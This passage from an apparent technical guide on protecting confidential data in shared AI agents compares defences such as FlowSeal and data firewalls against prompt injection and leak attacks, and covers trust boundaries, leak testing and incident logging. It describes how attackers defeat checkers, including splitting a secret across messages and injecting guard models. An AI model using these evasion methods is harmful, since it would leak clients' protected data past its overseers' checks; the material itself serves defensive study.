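| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |

The adapted attack did worse than the standard one in the Slack setting, possibly because disguising the instruction also made the agent less likely to follow it. If so, the low figure is due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. The zeros for the office workspace are not evidence for or against Progent, because the undefended model also ignored the planted instructions there.

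Averaged over the three settings, Progent reduced task completion from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. A stronger model might write better rules and reduce task completion less. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which develops security tools of this kind, and their results have not been peer reviewed.

These figures are of limited use to the broker because an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the planted instruction. A hint about the seller's limit would not have been counted. Narisetty and colleagues compared seven such defences and found that most of them control the agent's actions well but handle leaks and side channels poorly.

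### Coarser facts and structured messages

CaMeL also assumes that a model can write the whole plan from the user's request, but in a negotiation the next step depends on what the other side says. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) presents two filters for an assistant that has to hold this kind of open conversation with someone else's agent.

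The data abstraction firewall makes private information less precise before the assistant receives it, so the assistant can't reveal the exact details. For example, it replaces a home address with a departure from the Paris area, and an exact age with "adult". The firewall follows rules that a model derived from example conversations, and the outside agent can't send messages to it.

In the language converter firewall, a model translates each incoming message from the other agent into a form with fixed fields, such as a price, a date or a room type. Ordinary software then checks every field and discards whatever the form doesn't allow. Hotel names and other free text could still carry instructions, so the software replaces them with codes such as "hotel_1" and restores them in the assistant's reply. The translating model's mistakes matter less because the software checks its output.

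Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the two together against 864 attacks in conversations about travel, property and insurance. With GPT-5, the success rate fell from 84% to 10% for privacy attacks and from 60% to 3% for attacks that tried to manipulate the assistant's actions. The assistant completed its tasks at least as well as before. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so a current model might start from lower rates.

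In the broker's case, the two sides' agents could exchange forms with fields for the offer, the inspection date and the delivery terms. The forms would have no field for a buyer's claim that the seller had agreed to share its minimum price. The seller's service history could be reduced to "serviced every six months". But the minimum price is hard to make less precise without harming the seller, because an agent that knows only that the seller wants "around 90" might accept 88. The seller's agent therefore needs the exact figure, and something else has to stop it from telling the buyer.

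### Checking every message on its way out

FlowSeal puts that check between the agent and its tools. The operator registers each protected record, along with its owner and the people who may receive it. Software tracks which of these records the agent has read. When the agent tries to write to a document or send a message, the software looks up the destination. It allows messages to people the owner has approved and blocks messages to people the owner has barred. For everyone else, it gives the draft and the relevant records to a separate language model, which returns only "safe" or "blocked".

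Shim and colleagues compared FlowSeal with several sets of written instructions. The set shown in the table tells the agent to verify who is asking and wait for the owner's consent. The researchers attacked both with ordinary-looking requests that contained no planted instructions. The first three rows give the average share of protected items that leaked.

| Measure | Instructions only | FlowSeal |
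|---|---|---|
| Leaks through a shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Leaks through what the agent leaves unchanged | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Leaks when request and disclosure use separate channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 44.7% | 72.4% |
| Protected items delivered when the owner would consent | 66.6% | 32.7% |

The instructions failed because the agent often didn't recognise that it was disclosing anything, so it never started the consent procedure. FlowSeal checks every outgoing call, whether or not the agent recognises the risk. The agents used DeepSeek-V3.2. When Shim and colleagues repeated the shared-document attack with two other models, FlowSeal's leak rate stayed below 2%. All three models are older, so the 52.2% may not apply to a current agent with the same instructions.

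Shim and colleagues give the last row less attention than it deserves. The 72.4% comes from tasks that required no protected information. When the task was to share a record, and its owner would have agreed if asked, FlowSeal delivered less than a third of the items. Its agent asked for consent an average of 0.71 times per run, compared with about once for the other defences. If the agent failed two times out of three to give a finance director the company's own limit, the director would look for another way to get it.

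Shim and colleagues prove that no protected information reaches an unapproved person unless the checking model makes a mistake. The software guarantees that the check takes place, but the protection still depends heavily on the model's judgment. In the shared-document attack, replacing the checker with one that approved everything raised the leak rate from 0.5% to 24.9%. With one that blocked everything, the rate was 1.3%, but the agent completed none of its harmless tasks.

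FlowSeal also protects only one person's data from outsiders, and Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection out of their threat model. The broker would need separate labels for the buyer and the seller, and a way to keep the agent from following instructions in either client's documents.

The same experiments included Abdelnabi and colleagues' firewall, which leaked between 54.2% and 63.9% of items under the three attacks. But Shim and colleagues assumed that the agent already held the full records, so they turned off the part that makes private data less detailed. Their result therefore does not measure how well the two firewalls perform together.

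### Searching for strings or asking another model

The simplest filter searches each outgoing message for secret strings, as Harness-MU's output check does. It misses paraphrases, and a search for the seller's 90 might also block a message about a 90-day warranty.

A filter that uses another model can recognise a paraphrase and tell a price from a warranty, but not reliably. FlowSeal's checker sometimes missed values that the agent had reworded or placed inside longer sentences, and sometimes blocked harmless messages that mentioned a protected record by name. Shim and colleagues argue that a third method, which compares embeddings to measure how similar a message is to the secret, fails on short or restructured text.

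How well a model-based filter works depends partly on what it reads. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, Shim and colleagues compared FlowSeal with PrivacyChecker, in which a model judges the agent's whole record of work. That record included text from the attacker's page, which led the model to approve the disclosure. Under the attack that exploits what an agent leaves unchanged, 34.7% of the protected items leaked with PrivacyChecker. The agent could also ignore PrivacyChecker's verdicts. FlowSeal's checker read only the protected records and the draft, its verdict was binding, and the test found no leaks. The test counted only facts that appeared word for word, so it could have missed paraphrases.

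Even an isolated checker reads a draft that an attacker may have influenced. Narisetty and colleagues note that a model used as a guard can itself be vulnerable to injection. A broker could first run the string search, which would stop the exact figure however the draft was worded, and then use the model to look for hints in whatever remained. Shim and colleagues suggest a similar combination to save time and reduce errors in simple cases.

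Neither filter can protect a secret that is revealed in pieces if it checks each message separately. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) gives an example in which one agent contributes 12, another contributes 34, and a third joins them into the access code 1234. Each piece passes its own check, so only a check on the combined information can find the code. Shim and colleagues acknowledge that someone could get past a checker like theirs by splitting a fact this way. In the broker's case, the agent might tell the buyer on Monday that 84 is too low and on Thursday that 92 would be more than enough. Neither message contains the seller's minimum, but together they narrow it to the seven whole numbers from 85 to 91. To catch this, the filter would have to compare Thursday's draft with everything the buyer's company had already received, including the agent's rejections of earlier offers.

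## Where to draw trust boundaries in a deployment

The broker needs a filter that remembers everything the buyer has heard only because one agent serves both sides. Giving each side its own agent would avoid much of that work, but it costs more. To decide when the cost is justified, an operator has to know which people can safely share an agent. A trust boundary is the line around such a group, and the people inside it share three things:

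- Authority over tools. Anyone who can give the agent a task can try to make it use any access it has.
- Memory. What one person tells the agent may come up in another person's session.
- Influence. Text that one person wrote can change what the agent does for somebody else.

More people can usually influence a shared agent than can log in to it or give it tasks. A supplier who emails an invoice can do neither, but the supplier's text enters the agent's context when an employee asks about the invoice.

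### OpenClaw's rule of one boundary per gateway

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and reach through chat services such as Slack and WhatsApp. Its gateway is the server program that admits messages, routes each to a session, and applies the rules for tool use. Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, each gateway has one trust boundary. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority to use them. People who might attack each other need separate gateways, preferably under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

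A gateway can hold many conversations, each identified by a session key. The key determines which conversation the gateway loads, but it doesn't prove that the person asking may read it. OpenClaw therefore closes reports of "missing per-user authorization" without action if they treat the session key as a login.

By default, an OpenClaw agent that runs outside a sandbox can list, read and search every session on its gateway, including other users' transcripts. In February, the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (2026) rated a similar problem as moderately severe because it could expose transcripts between users who didn't fully trust each other. The fix limited each session's default access to itself and the sessions it had started. OpenClaw has since made every session visible by default again, and no longer treats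 that as a vulnerability in itself. An operator who needs the narrower setting should write it into the configuration and check it after each upgrade.

OpenClaw has also broadened its description of its intended users. In May, the description assumed a "single-user, personal-assistant model". By September, it also included "a team whose members trust each other" and listed group chats as a supported use. The May version already accepted an agent shared by one company team if they used it strictly for business, so the change is smaller than it looks. Neither version supports users who are hostile to each other.

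OpenClaw now lets teams give sessions named owners and see who else is present. Its *Multi-user mode* treats these features as conveniences and warns operators not to rely on them for isolation. Operators can also assign roles that limit which sessions and agents a person may use. Software enforces these roles, so they can stop a careless guest from exceeding those limits, but OpenClaw doesn't present them as a way to protect hostile users from each other.

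OpenClaw recommends that operators first decide who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and only then consider the model, assuming that someone can manipulate the model. These limits should also cover the agent's own settings, since an agent that can change who may message it can move the trust boundary. According to OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, OpenClaw used to block the agent from changing a list of settings. It now lists the few settings the agent may change and rejects all other changes, so a setting nobody thought about stays protected.

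### A procedure for choosing the separation

An operator can choose a boundary in four steps:

1. List the parties and what each would gain from the others' data. Include the operator, any company that processes the data, and outsiders whose text the agent reads.
2. List what the parties would share, including tools, logins, document stores, memory, caches and logs. For each item, note who can read it and who can change it.
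3. Ask what the worst user could make the agent do if the model obeyed every message. This is too pessimistic for many models, but it makes the answer depend on permissions, which the operator can check.
4. Choose the least costly separation that would leave every party with a worst case they could accept.

The fourth step has four main options, from the weakest separation to the strongest:

- Instructions are enough if a leak would do little harm and nobody has much reason to keep trying.
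- External checks suit people who need the same agent but have different rights, as long as a program can test the rule. It might test a file's owner, a message's recipients or the amount of a payment.
- Separate contexts suit people who don't need each other's data and whose tools can't reach beyond their own records.
- Separate agents, each with its own logins, stores and server process, suit people who would gain by attacking each other. They are also safer if the agent has tools too broad to check, such as one that can run any command.

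An operator will often need more than one of these. For example, the buyer and seller may need separate agents, while the buyer's agent still needs a check that stops it from revealing the price limit to the purchasing clerk.

Two agents on the same OpenClaw gateway don't fit the last description, because by default each can read the other's sessions. OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* describes Fleet, an experimental tool that gives each customer a "cell", which is a complete gateway in its own container with its own storage, logins, chat accounts and network. Operators can put riskier cells in virtual machines, and OpenClaw advises separate machines when customers are hostile or don't trust the same host operator.

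### Three deployments

The procedure gives different results for a company with 40 employees, a bank with 10,000 customers, and the broker.

| | Company's team assistant | Bank's support agent | Broker's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | One gateway for the team, another for HR | A new context for each customer | One agent per side, and a small program to compare limits |
| Identity | Each employee's own account | The customer's login to the bank | A named login for each person at both companies |
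| Credentials | Access only to folders that everyone in the channel may read | A short-lived token for one customer's records | Separate accounts, neither of which can open the other side's store |
| Memory | Notes stay in the channel unless a person approves wider use | Private notes for each customer | A separate store for each side, with the director's notes kept from the clerk |
| Output | Replies that everyone in the channel may read | Replies only to the logged-in customer | Forms with fixed fields, and one yes-or-no answer from the comparison |
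| Approvals | The data's owner for releases, a manager for deletions | The customer for account changes, the bank for large refunds | Each side for its own offers, both sides for the comparison |

An engineer at the company might be curious about colleagues' salaries. If the team's agent could open the payroll, the least trustworthy user could get all of it. Moving payroll to an HR gateway that engineers can't message prevents this, and the information left on the team's gateway would interest a curious colleague much less. The company can then rely on instructions for smaller matters, such as which office gossip to omit from a summary.

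OpenClaw's *Team setup* has suitable defaults for such a team. The agent replies only when someone mentions it in an approved channel, and an administrator has to approve each person's first private chat. OpenClaw recommends individual sign-in because people who share a password appear as the same person, so the records can't show who asked for what. The company can also require guests to work in a sandbox without access to the team's files.

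The bank faces more determined users, since access to another customer's account could be worth thousands of dollars. But its agent needs only a few tools, such as ones for looking up a fee and opening a complaint. Reid and colleagues consulted companies about their use of agents and found that some limit customer-facing agents to narrow jobs like these. If the lookup tool takes the customer's identity from the login, even a malicious customer can only make the agent read their own records. A visitor who hasn't logged in should get only public information.

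A full OpenClaw cell for each of 10,000 customers would therefore cost a lot and add little protection. But a software company whose customers are competitors and whose agent runs code for them should give each customer its own cell, because one customer's code might gain access to another's files.

In the broker's case, both sides have $14,000 to gain and can spend weeks trying to learn the other's limit. With separate agents, a buyer who gains complete control of the buyer's agent still can't get the seller's limit from it, because the agent never received that limit. The seller's limit goes to the seller's agent and the comparison program. The broker still has to check the forms and the comparison, and no longer has a single agent that can explain to both sides why their positions are so far apart.

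Each side can run its own agent instead of having the broker run it. Reid and colleagues describe an arrangement in which organisations govern their own agents under shared rules, which a mediating party may set. The buyer could run its agent on its own machine and send the broker only completed forms. If the broker runs the buyer's agent, the buyer has to trust the broker as well.

### The operator's own interests

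Separate cells protect customers from each other, but not from the operator. OpenClaw states that every customer of a Fleet host must trust its operator. An administrator of the host can read a cell's data, replace its software or enter its container.

The broker may also have a reason to favour one side. At a 5% commission, it would earn $5,950 from a sale at $119,000 and $4,550 from a sale at $91,000. One line in the instructions for the buyer's agent could make that agent recommend higher offers, and the buyer would see only advice that seemed reasonable. The broker could do this without revealing the seller's limit, so a test for leaks might find nothing.

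The company that supplies the model may also receive the data. IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator, warns that OpenClaw may send users' messages, files and emails to an outside model provider without their knowledge. The first step of the procedure should therefore list that provider alongside the broker's staff.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. The broker can tell both sides who can read their data, which company supplies the model, what instructions each agent has, and how the broker earns money. Clients can then go elsewhere or ask for a flat fee, which would remove the broker's reason to prefer a higher price. Disclosure doesn't prove that the broker is telling the truth, but clients may have a legal claim if the broker's statement turns out to be false.

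An independent auditor can compare the statement with the actual system by reading the code and instructions, checking who has opened each store, and running test negotiations. To look for favouritism, the auditor could repeat a negotiation and change only whether the broker earns a commission or a flat fee. A difference in the agents' advice would be evidence of bias. An audit that finds nothing is evidence only about the cases and period it covered. It can't rule out that the broker copied the files beforehand or changed the instructions afterwards.

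Confidential computing can reduce the need to trust the broker's administrators. A processor with this feature runs a program in protected memory that the machine's administrator can't normally read. It can also issue an attestation, a signed statement that contains a fingerprint of the software it loaded. Both sides' engineers could build the comparison program from its published code and check that its fingerprint matches the one in the attestation before submitting their limits.

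An attestation shows that the expected program is running, provided that the processor and its manufacturer's keys are sound. Researchers have broken some of these protections. The attestation also doesn't show that the program is fair, since a biased program has a valid fingerprint too. If the program is ten lines of code, both engineers can read it and check for bias themselves. For a whole agent, the fingerprint could cover the model and its instructions, but nobody can tell from reading a model's weights whether it favours sellers. Attestation also doesn't protect the seller's limit if the seller has put it in an ordinary folder that the broker can open.

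### Testing a boundary

The simplest test uses marked values, which are invented details that appear nowhere else, such as a different made-up invoice number in each store and each private chat. After a series of conversations, the tester searches for the seller's numbers in everything connected with the buyer, including the model's context, tool calls, saved notes and temporary files. If one appears in the buyer's context, the boundary has failed, even if the agent never mentioned it. Because each number is unique, a match also shows where the data came from. The search can't find paraphrases or hints.

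Test conversations should be at least as long as real ones, because many models in Muses-Bench leaked more in later rounds. The tester should also restart sessions, add new people to channels, and remove and later restore someone's access. Authorised users should make requests throughout, so that the test also measures utility.

To find hints, the tester can make the comparison that noninterference requires, running the same conversation with only the secret changed. In the broker's case, the test could work as follows:

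1. Write a fixed set of questions for the buyer, or have a program play the buyer with the same instructions every time.
2. Run 100 conversations with the seller's limit at 90 and 100 with it at 100. Start each one from the same memory, and keep the documents, model and settings the same.
3. Save everything the buyer can see, including refusals, delays and session records.
4. Give these records, without the limits, to a person or a model that has studied similar conversations. Ask which limit was in use each time.

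If the limit has no effect on what the buyer sees, the guesses should be right about half the time. Suppose 120 of the 200 are right. Luck alone would produce a result at least that good only about three times in a thousand, so the agent is probably leaking. The agent that called an offer "promising" in 60% of runs with one limit and 40% with the other would lead to about 120 correct guesses.

The tester has to keep the permitted exchanges the same in both sets of conversations. A seller with a higher limit would normally make higher offers, which the buyer is allowed to see, so the test will detect ordinary bargaining unless the offers are identical. The comparison program should also give the same answer in both sets. It does here, because the buyer's maximum of 120 is above both 90 and 100.

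A result near 50% applies only to the questions asked, and someone else might notice a clue that the guesser missed. Small leaks also take many more conversations to detect. If the clues let the guesser answer correctly only 52% of the time, the tester would need about 3,900 conversations for an 80% chance of detecting the leak at the usual 5% significance level. The tester should repeat the test after any change to the model, the instructions or the surrounding software, since an upgrade can change a default without the user seeing any difference.

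### Logs and incidents

Tests can't cover everything, so the operator also needs a log of what the agent does in use. For each tool call, the log should include the authenticated person, the session, the credential, the call's arguments and the software's decision. For each message, it should include who could read it and which protected items were in the context. Without these details, the broker might find out that the limit leaked but not which of the buyer's employees saw it.

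A feature designed for collaboration may not keep a complete record of who prompted the agent. OpenClaw's multi-user mode lists the people who have prompted each session, but it saves this list on a best-effort basis and normally stops adding people at 32.

Logs also contain secrets. OpenClaw saves transcripts as files that anyone with access to the disk can read. The broker should keep the buyer's and seller's logs apart and, where possible, record a document's identifier instead of its contents. A log that only the broker controls is poor evidence in a complaint against the broker. Sending both sides a fingerprint of each day's log would let them detect later changes, but it wouldn't show that the original entries were true.

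OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* describes what to do when an attacker may have taken over a gateway. The operator first stops the gateway and closes outside access, then replaces passwords and keys, and then reviews logs, transcripts and recent configuration changes. The operator also collects evidence for a report, including what the attacker sent and what the agent did.

If the buyer may have learned the seller's limit, the broker should also pause the negotiation and save the records before clearing any memory. The logs should show who could have seen the figure and whether it reached any saved notes, so that the broker can remove it. The broker should tell the seller before the seller makes another offer. Replacing a leaked password is easy, but the broker can't make the buyer forget that the seller would accept 90. Its contract should therefore state in advance what happens after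 a leak, such as whether the seller can withdraw or claim compensation.

### Guidance from NIST and OpenAI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, with added guidance, tailored from a standard baseline. NIST proposes overlays for uses that include single-agent and multi-agent systems. These categories are based on the number of agents, but the broker's difficulty comes from the number of parties and would exist with only one agent. The overlays could still help, since they are meant to protect the confidentiality of information, but the ones for agents are still in development.

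OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers to keep untrusted text out of high-priority instructions, pass data between steps in fixed formats, and test the agent's decisions as well as its final answers. The fixed formats serve the same purpose as the broker's forms. OpenAI also recommends clear instructions with examples as the best way to prevent misunderstandings. This is compatible with OpenClaw's advice to consider the model last, because that advice is about people who try to manipulate the agent. Against attacks, OpenAI recommends several layers of protection and warns that its own input filters are "not foolproof".

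OpenAI's advice on approvals fits a shared agent less well. OpenAI recommends that end users confirm every operation that uses an MCP tool, including reads. In a shared agent, that could let the seller approve a request for the buyer's data. A developer could follow all of OpenAI's advice and still put the buyer and the seller in one context, because none of it specifies which users may share an agent.
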